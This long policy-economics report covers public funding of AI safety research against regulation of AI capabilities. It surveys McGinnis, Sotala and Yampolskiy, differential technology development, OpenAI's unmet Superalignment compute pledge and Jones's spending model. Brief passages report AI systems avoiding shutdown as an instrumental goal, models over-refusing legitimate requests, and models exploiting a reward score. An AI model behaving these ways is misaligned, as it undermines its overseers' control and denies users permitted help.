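# Public Funding for AI Safety Work and Regulation of AI Capabilities

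## What can a government do about AI safety, and where did the idea of funding it come from?

Governments can pay for research and testing that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to do serious harm, and they can restrict or penalise the building of more powerful systems. A government can do both, but the two approaches differ in who bears the cost, how much they rely on force and what they assume about the technology. An early argument for public funding dates from 2010, and later writers have disputed most of its premises.

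### Safety work, capability development and regulation

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to stop AI systems causing serious harm, by accident or misuse. In a capability evaluation, for example, testers check before a model's release whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review commissioned by the UK government, recommends such evaluations together with threat modelling and incident reporting, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The field is best known for concerns about runaway machines, but it also covers other risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, found work on many kinds of hazard and urged closer ties with system safety, an older engineering discipline.

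Capability development is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better, faster or more cheaply, such as training a larger model on more data. Capability regulation is rules that restrict, delay or set conditions on building or releasing more capable systems. An example would be a law that barred a company from releasing a model until a government office had approved its test results.

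Some safety work also develops capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers class this as an alignment method, a way of making a system behave as people want. But a model that has only been through its first training is erratic and poor at following instructions, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the same procedure also makes it more usable. A government that funded this work would therefore help improve the product as well as make it safer.

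Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, raises the same difficulty. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) treats it as dual-purpose and proposes a safety fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general capability stays below a set limit. Successful safety work can also do harm, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of that risk.

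An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't reflect it. For example, if a company sells access to a model and a customer uses it to attack a hospital's computers, patients whose operations are cancelled are harmed by a sale they had no part in. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for testing models is a public good, so the laboratory that paid for it benefits little more than its rivals do.

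A safety tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe, not a tax collected by a government. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a familiar version, in which developers push too hard on harmlessness and get a model that refuses too much. The tax in this case is lost usefulness, such as when the model turns away a chemistry student as well as a poisoner.

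### The instruments, from least to most compulsory

A government can also do nothing new. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* begins its list of approaches with this option, the libertarian position that the state should enforce existing laws and otherwise help the industry regulate itself.

| Instrument | What a developer must do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and government laboratories | Nothing, unless it takes the money | Taxpayers |
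| Tax credits and purchasing | Nothing, but safer conduct earns a smaller tax bill or a contract | Taxpayers and the developer, in shares that depend on the terms |
| Disclosure duties | Report or publish what it knows about its systems' risks | The developer, mostly in staff time |
| Mandatory standards | Test or build its systems in a prescribed way | The developer, and its customers through prices |
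| Liability and fines | Pay after causing harm or breaking a rule | The developer or its insurer; victims receive damages and the state receives fines |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before building or selling | The developer, in fees and delay, and customers who wait |

Most of these already exist for AI somewhere, or have serious advocates. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, a government body to study what the most advanced models can do and what dangers they carry, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). In the United States, the America First Policy Institute asks Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* to give the equivalent body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a basis in law and more money. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates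 AI Incident Reporting*, this duty is meant to narrow the gap between what the leading companies know and what governments know. California has a transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, which the campaign group Encode helped bring about.

Governments can also use stronger compulsion. The AI Act is the first comprehensive legal framework written for AI. LawAI notes that product liability law, data protection law and industry-specific rules applied to AI earlier, but only incidentally. Licensing has had support inside the American government. According to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it.

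The options further down the table shift more of the cost from taxpayers to developers and their customers, but taxpayers always pay some of it. Even a licensing system needs publicly funded experts in government to read the incident reports and judge the test results, and a government laboratory is one place to train them.

### McGinnis's argument for grants

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued for public funding in *Accelerating AI* (2010), an essay in his university's law review. He was responding to two fears, that humans would lose control of machines smarter than themselves and that AI would make war more destructive. Bill Joy, former chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had answered the first fear by proposing "relinquishment", which meant abandoning any technology that could lead to such machines, but McGinnis thought this could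 not work.

His first reason was that computing power had become essential to national defence. The United States, for example, had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He argued that no state would give up such a technology alone, and that if the United States did, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. Relinquishment would therefore realistically require a global agreement.

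A global agreement needs inspection, and McGinnis argued that AI would be harder to inspect than the atomic bomb. Building a bomb takes a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, yet international bodies still could not verify a ban. AI could be developed in many ways, some undiscovered, and a researcher could work on it in a garage. A domestic ban would fare little better, because the work is easy to do and the commercial rewards are large. Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath against dangerous research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments would not let others keep the oath, and that even willing scientists could not comply, since nobody can tell in advance which discovery will advance AI.

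These arguments count against bans, but they do not show that funding would help. To make that case, McGinnis argued that AI need not want to take power. Animals put their own welfare first because evolution favoured those that did, and AI did not evolve that way. He thought the more likely danger was a system indifferent to human welfare, which would be much easier to fix than a malevolent one because programmers could make it weigh human values. He called a system that would not use its autonomy to endanger people "friendly AI", a term he took from the Singularity Institute, a research group. He argued that public support would give developers a reason to take the problem seriously, and that friendly systems could help guard against unfriendly ones if they kept a head start in computing power.

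McGinnis proposed paying for the work through grants rather than prizes. He doubted that prizes would work because they need a measurable goal, and the government had no clear requirements for a friendly AI project, no good definition of the finished product, and no intermediate milestone worth rewarding. For a grant, experts only have to judge whether a proposal is promising. He suggested copying the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose among projects, starting with a modest budget that could grow if the programme showed results.

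That model involves more control than McGinnis's slogan of supporting rather than regulating implies. The legal scholar Bloomfield, who studied the National Institutes of Health as a regulator, shows that grantmakers also govern laboratory safety, research ethics and data sharing. Unlike a statute, however, grant conditions bind only those who take the grant, so a company with plenty of private capital can ignore them.

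McGinnis welcomed the overlap between safety work and capability development. He wanted AI to progress faster, and his panels were to pick projects that would both advance it and supply safeguards. He argued that biotechnology and nanotechnology were moving too quickly for governments to follow, and that AI was the one technology that could help assess the others, by sorting information and giving early warning of dangers.

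The military premise has held up well. In June 2026 the White House issued two directives in one week to speed up the use of AI across government and the national security agencies, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the AI race* (Bego, 2026) finds that defence technology is booming and that the line between civil and military work is blurring. The idea that advanced AI could be built in a garage has held up badly. The leading models of 2026 come from data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, though this is less help to a government trying to police smaller projects or copied models.

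### How the survey of Sotala and Yampolskiy weighed funding against regulation

A few years later, Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville reviewed the proposals then in circulation in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). The paper deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. Its chapter on regulating research includes McGinnis's grants alongside proposals he would have disliked.

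Several of those proposals relied on review boards. Yampolskiy had himself suggested boards like those that oversee medical experiments at universities. Their powers would range from supervision to outright bans, and they would encourage safety research. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Wilson drafted the outline of a treaty that would require states to regulate or suspend research once experts agreed on a "reasonable level of concern". McGinnis and the AI researcher Shane Legg had both proposed funding safety work. Legg wanted a body that would act like a venture capitalist, backing promising safety teams and dropping those that made no significant progress.

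Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted many of the arguments against regulation. It would have to be global, and a country that expected a military advantage might speed up while others held back. Nobody had found a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI that a law could use. Interest groups would lobby, and developers who thought the danger overblown might follow only the letter of the law. They were still "generally supportive of regulation", though unsure what form it should take. They noted that states had brought many other technologies under international rules, and they considered an arms race among the worst outcomes they could imagine. They also doubted that AGI would be as easy to conceal as McGinnis supposed, because cutting-edge research tends to need large investments.

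The survey gives no separate verdict on grants, but it contains two objections to relying on them. The first is that making only some systems safe is not enough, because a single unsafe one could do the damage. McGinnis's only answer to this was the head start. The second objection is to his claim about machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy set out the argument that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so a merely indifferent system could become dangerous without an inherited will to power. They add that human values are hard to state precisely enough for a machine. If so, overcoming that indifference is a hard research problem, which strengthens the case for funding the work but is also a reason not to count on its results.

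Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite other writers who still recommended more public funding for safety research rather than regulation, which they feared would deprive society of some of the benefits of AI. They also cite the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warned that researchers might look for ways around rules imposed from outside. Everitt and colleagues say that AI policies at the time already relied heavily on grants, joint public and private investment and tax concessions, while work on ethics and law was at a preliminary stage. In the European Union, public bodies and their industry partners had committed more than 3 billion euros to AI and robotics in general, not specifically to safety.

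### Differential technology development

The survey mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that society should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Doing this requires both instruments. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, and was republished in a peer-reviewed journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Its model case is climate policy, where governments have sped up the development of low-emission technologies to limit the damage done by older ones.

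Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories. A coal-fired power station, for example, is a *risk-increasing* technology. Equipment that captures its carbon is a *safety* technology, because it modifies the risky technology itself. A sea wall is a *defensive* technology, because it reduces the harm without changing the power station. A solar farm is a *substitute*, because it provides a similar benefit at less risk. In AI, a model that can find and exploit software flaws would be risk-increasing. Training it to refuse criminal requests would be a safety technology, a tool that repairs the flaws before they are exploited would be defensive, and a narrower program that does the customer's job but can't hack would be a substitute. The policy is to delay risk-increasing technologies and advance the other three kinds.

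Funding safety work and restricting capabilities are parts of one policy, because both help safety advances arrive before the capabilities that require them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this by comparing two levels. The capability frontier is the most capable system a developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the most capable system it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its safety range is above its capability frontier.

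Funding and regulation can work together, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the safety range starts six units above the frontier and rises by three units a year, while the frontier rises by five. The margin shrinks by two units a year and is gone in three years. Grants that raise safety progress to four units a year would make the margin last six years, as would a rule that slows the frontier to four. With both, the margin would stop shrinking.

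Safety funding and capabilities regulation also affect each other. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers double their speed, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of evaluating risks, which is far less useful if nobody can hold back a system that fails the evaluation. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that slower scaling gives legislatures and regulators, as well as laboratories, more time. But delay can also increase risk. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), weak safety research calls for a longer slowdown, and a low monthly risk over many more months can add up to a greater total risk.

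Sandbrink and colleagues say their principle requires that someone can foresee a technology's effects, or at least recognise them in time, and that someone can change the timing of its arrival. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and offer the principle as one way to find policy options, for use alongside broader governance.

The first condition is the harder one for AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already noted that people who accept the principle can draw opposite conclusions from it. Some think AGI development should wait until researchers know which designs are safe, while others think it should start early, when computers are still weak enough to keep progress gradual. McGinnis would also have counted AI as a defensive technology and paid to speed it up, because he valued it as a warning system against other technologies.

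## Why might companies spend too little on safety, and how much public money could be justified?

Public funding for AI safety is justified only if companies would otherwise do too little safety work. McGinnis and most later writers assumed they would. Economists and lawyers have since given four reasons why this might be true. Each implies a different remedy, and only one directly supports grants.

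### Why a company might underspend

Much of the harm an unsafe model could do would fall on people who never bought it, like the hospital patients in the earlier example. A company deciding how much to spend on precautions counts the customers it might lose but not the cancelled operations. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, mention the textbook case of a factory that pollutes a river. Taxing the pollution gives the factory a reason to clean up. The same reasoning supports charging AI companies for harm to outsiders, through either a tax or liability for damages. Bryan and Teodoridis think such a charge is much harder to set for AI because the harms keep changing. For example, the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and never used the words "large language model".

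A charge also deters a company less when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use an AI system to release a worse virus. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, ended 2025 with about $20 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

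Suppose, for example, that a company can pay at most $50 billion, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that halved the chance would save society $500 million a year on average, but it would save the company only $25 million. If the precaution cost $100 million a year, the company would lose money by taking it. Raising the legal damages would not change this, because the company still could not pay more than $50 billion. Either someone else has to cover damages above that amount, such as an insurer or (in Friedman's proposal) the company's rivals, or the government has to require the precaution before anything goes wrong.

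Safety methods are also public goods, which rivals can copy. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling very advanced AI and said it planned to share the results broadly and help make other companies' models safe. If a testing method costs $100 million to develop and is worth $40 million to each of five developers, it is worth $200 million to the industry, but no single developer has a reason to pay for it. This is the usual argument for public research funding, and it is the problem that grants and government laboratories fit best. Bryan and Teodoridis include safety among the kinds of work that may be easier to encourage outside the private sector. They warn that academics follow incentives too, choosing projects with journals and grant panels in mind, which can narrow what they study.

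Races are a different problem, because a cautious company loses its position as well as money. Friedman describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each is better off pressing on whatever the others do. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told Gilson (2026) that the laboratories reason in a similar way. They think that slowing down alone won't stop the race, and that "maybe I'm safer than the other people". Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this description. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to slow down, but its draft prospectus for investors describes a steady run of new releases as necessary to stay competitive. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* noted that it had released another model only the week before. A grant would do little about this, but a rule that bound every developer at once would do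 more, if a government could make it hold across borders.

The case for public money depends on which market failure it is meant to correct. If the concern is harm to bystanders, the best remedy is to make developers pay for that harm. Grants are second best, though a government might choose them if it can't make developers pay.

### The case that the market already rewards safety

Some people in the industry think the problem is smaller than this. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relays Amodei's view that Anthropic has done well commercially because of its work on safety, since businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that companies competing to sell coding assistants have to make models that do what the programmer asked, so control may improve as a by-product of competition. They add that larger models may be easier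 to align and interpret. If so, a rule limiting model size could block the research that would have made them safe.

Bryan and Teodoridis use nuclear power as a historical example. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of reactor types with very different safety records and prospects, and the US government subsidised research and liability insurance. By 1962, however, the Atomic Energy Commission would accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules had come to favour the same designs. The world ended up with light water reactors, which even at the time were not the most promising choice for safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that governments should usually hold companies liable for harm after it happens rather than restrict them in advance, and should keep restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. If liability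 is too strong, however, a company bears most of the losses from an experiment and collects only part of the gains, so it experiments too little.

More competition could also lead companies to do either more or less for safety. Bryan and Teodoridis cite a model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which companies care about both profit and morality and can sell either a safer product or a slightly better one. Fierce competition makes it harder for a company that chooses the safer product to win a sale. But it also lowers profits, so the company gives up less by making that choice.

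There is some evidence that companies do slow development when they see risks. In its public prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Reputation may also matter, though clearly more to some companies than to others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on their safety practices. Anthropic came top overall and led in five of six areas, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France all failed.

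The market argument is weak because customers pay for their own protection. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its files or invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, because it gains almost nothing from the refusal. The market therefore probably rewards reliability fairly well but underpays for preventing misuse and large accidents. Existing liability has the same gap, since it deters companies least when the damage would exceed what they can pay.

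### What share of company effort goes on safety?

No developer publishes an audited figure for safety spending. The most useful number comes from Anthropic, which said in a 2026 blog post that 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety during one sample week in July. For the part of that work driven by AI, the share was 12%. The Indian Express reported these figures alongside the company's draft prospectus, which gives no total for safety research and describes the returns on it as unclear. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people.

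These percentages are hard to convert into dollar amounts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have been about $250 million. But the 6% figure covers a single week in 2026 and leaves out salaries, which came to $2.9 billion across the whole company. It also depends on what counts as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful, so a company that counted all of that training as safety would report a much larger share than one that counted none of it, even if both did the same work.

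Another way to estimate the share is to count publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which goes back only to 2023. He had a language model estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve for each company. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the reverse of what most people in the field would have guessed.

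The result reflects publishing habits more than effort. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate website that Finke had not searched. Another noted that the laboratories are often willing to publish safety work but rarely publish research that improves their best models, so counting publications tends to overstate the share of their work that goes to safety. DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications. Finke himself said the measurement was accurate but its connection to what he wanted to know was doubtful.

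The only figure left is a weak one, that the company with the best safety grade devotes 6% of its research computing to safety. Other companies may well devote less, but nobody has shown that they do. A low share also doesn't prove underinvestment, because the right share might be low. Stronger evidence comes from a company that announced how much it thought it should spend.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

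On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said that failure could lead to human extinction, and it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips.

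The promise was less generous than it sounded because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown a lot since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Even if OpenAI had delivered the full fifth of its 2023 compute, spread over four years, it would have been a small part of the company's total by the end.

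OpenAI never came close to giving its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team drew on the ordinary computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

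Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after that, and another said it had been bad from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members elsewhere. By August about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, as Tech Brew reported.

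OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and his sources were anonymous. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research department so that they would not be cloistered. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. A company could close a separate safety team and still do more safety work overall, but that would not explain the refused requests, which came while the team still existed.

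In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026. Robinson thinks companies are not nearly careful enough, and he blames culture more than missing rules. If he is right, a larger safety budget would help less than its size suggests, because the same managers would decide what to do with the findings.

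OpenAI had said that the research might decide whether humanity survived, yet it gave the chips to other projects when they were scarce. One company's broken promise can't establish how the whole industry behaves, but it shows how competition affects day-to-day decisions. Any government that wanted to require or subsidise a share of spending on safety would also have to specify how to count it, which OpenAI never did, according to one of Kahn's sources.

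### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Even if companies spend too little on safety, how much would be enough is a separate question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to answer it with standard economics. He started from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to deal with a disease that had a death rate of around 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

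US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. This figure reflects what many people would pay to avoid small risks, rather than the price of any particular person's life. If 100 people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US GDP per person is about $85,000, so avoiding a 1% risk of death for everyone in the country would be worth more than a year's GDP.

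To get from there to a budget, Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. An extra dollar of risk reduction costs them a dollar of consumption now, and it slightly raises the chance that they will be alive to enjoy the future. They should keep spending until the two are equal. In symbols, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV, where c is consumption, x is spending on risk reduction, u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption, δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe and βV is the discounted value of future life. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives the formula

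s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is that spending divided by consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. δ is the risk, and v is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption.

Jones guesses that η is at least 0.01. At 0.01, 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He takes δ to be 1% over the next two decades. Dividing $10 million by annual consumption per person, about $56,000, gives around 180. The formula then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP, even when he places no value on future generations.

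The full model replaces the guess about η with a curve. Jones assumes that the danger arrives in ten years and that half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, another year's GDP would eliminate half of the remainder, and so on. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk, lowering total risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

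| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
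| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Safety spending falls below the baseline when it works badly, because it achieves less, and when it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges he chose, such as 0% to 2% for the starting risk. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It rose to 18.4% when he counted one future generation, and to 20.7% when he instead let the starting risk go as high as 10%.

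### When the best amount is zero

In 33.1% of the main simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because even the first dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying the effectiveness of spending by what people would pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk. Spending is worthwhile only if the result is above one. His baseline gives 3. If the removable risk were one-fifth as large, or spending one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%.

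The best amount was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations, zero in about one-third, and somewhere in between in fewer than two in 100. Taken literally, the model hardly ever recommends the kind of modest research programme that governments consider. This is because Jones treats all spending as one activity in which returns fall smoothly, which leaves no place for a few cheap projects that do a lot of good before the returns drop off. The one-third figure also depends on the ranges he drew from, which he chose for illustration, so it is not the probability that AI safety spending is useless.

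### How well does the estimate hold up?

The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix units. Jones sets income for the whole ten-year period equal to one, but he enters the value of life as 180 years of consumption, as if the period lasted a single year. That makes safety look about ten times better value than his own figures imply. In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. On this arithmetic, the baseline is another case in which the best amount to spend is zero.

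The case for very large spending is stronger if the risk is higher. In a 2023 survey, which Friedman cites, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. At 5%, spending the same year of GDP would remove 1.25 percentage points of risk, a benefit worth $125,000 against a cost of $85,000. How much spending is justified therefore depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%, and surveys are a poor way to find out. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect such forecasts in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, and quotes critics who think the survey framed its questions from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

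The rough formula holds up better after the correction, though it gives a smaller number. The result is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person in total, not per year. Spread over ten years, that is $100 per person per year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States. This is still more than 100 times the rough figure of $250 million for Anthropic's safety computing, and Jones's remark to Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" would probably still be true.

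But the rough calculation depends on an elasticity of 0.01, which nobody has measured. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts two question marks over it in his slides. In the full model, the elasticity follows from the assumed curve and ranges from 0.058 to 0.70 across the cases Jones reports. The full model therefore treats spending as roughly six to 70 times as effective as the rough one does, which accounts for much of the gap between 1.8% and 15.8%. Researchers could at least track infection rates during Covid-19, but they have no record of AI extinction risk falling after money was spent on reducing it.

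In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts his main conclusion but questions the value he puts on a life. She notes that agencies use the $10 million figure for things like car safety, where the people who pay are mostly the people who benefit. To see what a country will pay to prevent extinction, she looked at asteroids. She estimates that US planetary defence work, including a successful 2022 test in which NASA changed an asteroid's path, cut the chance of Americans being wiped out over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that is around 4,000 lives saved on average. On a generous estimate the work cost $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million a life, whereas Jones's method would have used $7.5 million.

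Chevalier's calculation measures what governments have done, which may differ from what they ought to do. Americans support asteroid defence, and only 9% in a 2023 survey she cites thought NASA shouldn't do it. She suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small risks, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. She also points to free-riding, since an asteroid defence protects everyone and most countries therefore pay nothing towards it. The same would be true of alignment research paid for by the United States. This is the copying problem again, among countries rather than companies. It strengthens the case for public funding in principle, but makes any one government less likely to provide enough.

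It is also unclear what the money would be for. Jones's "mitigation" covers anything that lowers the risk, and his main comparison, the 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19, was mostly economic activity that people gave up. The equivalent for AI would include income lost by building systems more slowly, as well as spending on measures such as stockpiling vaccines against an engineered virus. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most of the measures experts propose affect both. He also notes that all AI investment came to about 1% of US GDP when he was writing, so Jones's minimum for safety would have matched everything the country was spending on AI. Jones also doesn't say who should pay. His model has no companies, and its formula doesn't distinguish a government grant from a regulation that costs developers the same amount.

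Nobody could spend sums like these on safety research in the near future. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. That is six times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, and over 100 times what Anthropic paid its staff in 2025. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people. A sudden, large increase in funding would mostly raise the salaries of the few researchers who already know the subject, or go to people who relabel their existing work as safety research.

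A smaller programme needs to reduce risk by less to justify its cost, but it is just as hard to check whether it does. If 340 million American lives are worth $10 million each, then $1 billion of public money pays for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by about three in 10 million. A good testing method that every laboratory adopted might lower it by far more. A badly chosen project might do nothing, and one that made models more capable without making them safer could raise the risk. Jones's formula doesn't distinguish between these projects because it covers only total spending. McGinnis's suggestion of a modest budget that grows if it shows results suits this uncertainty better than a fixed share of GDP, provided that somebody checks the results.

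## Does safety work also make AI more reliable and more trusted?

The case for public funding so far depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows. Safety work would be easier to justify if it also brought ordinary economic gains. Such gains would be co-benefits, meaning benefits a policy delivers besides its main purpose. The usual argument is that safety work makes AI systems more reliable, reliability earns trust, trust leads more people and businesses to use AI, and wider use raises economic output.

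British ministers have made this argument for several grant programmes. When Peter Kyle launched one as technology secretary, he said that he wanted to speed up AI adoption and that public trust was central to the plan, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. In March 2025, the government promised in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that new research would "increase public confidence in the technology, driving up adoption and boosting growth". In February 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" in the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. He was announcing more money for the Alignment Project, which funds research on making advanced systems do what people intend.

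The UK government gave researchers a different reason for funding alignment research. Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, warns that without better alignment research, future systems might operate in ways people can't fully understand or control. Both reasons could be true, but wanting more confidence in AI favours improving products people already use, while fear of losing control favours studying systems that don't exist yet.

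The gain also shrinks at each step from reliability to trust, use and output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme makes AI systems 10% more reliable and that each later step passes on 30% of the improvement. Trust then rises by 3%, use by 0.9% and output by less than 0.3%. But greater reliability can raise output without any change in trust, because people spend less time checking for mistakes.

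### From safety work to reliability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that improved a product. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 to teach systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The second model in this method predicts people's judgments by giving each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

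P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A scores two points higher. When the developer trains the main model to score well, it adds a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behavior. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that score well but nobody wants.

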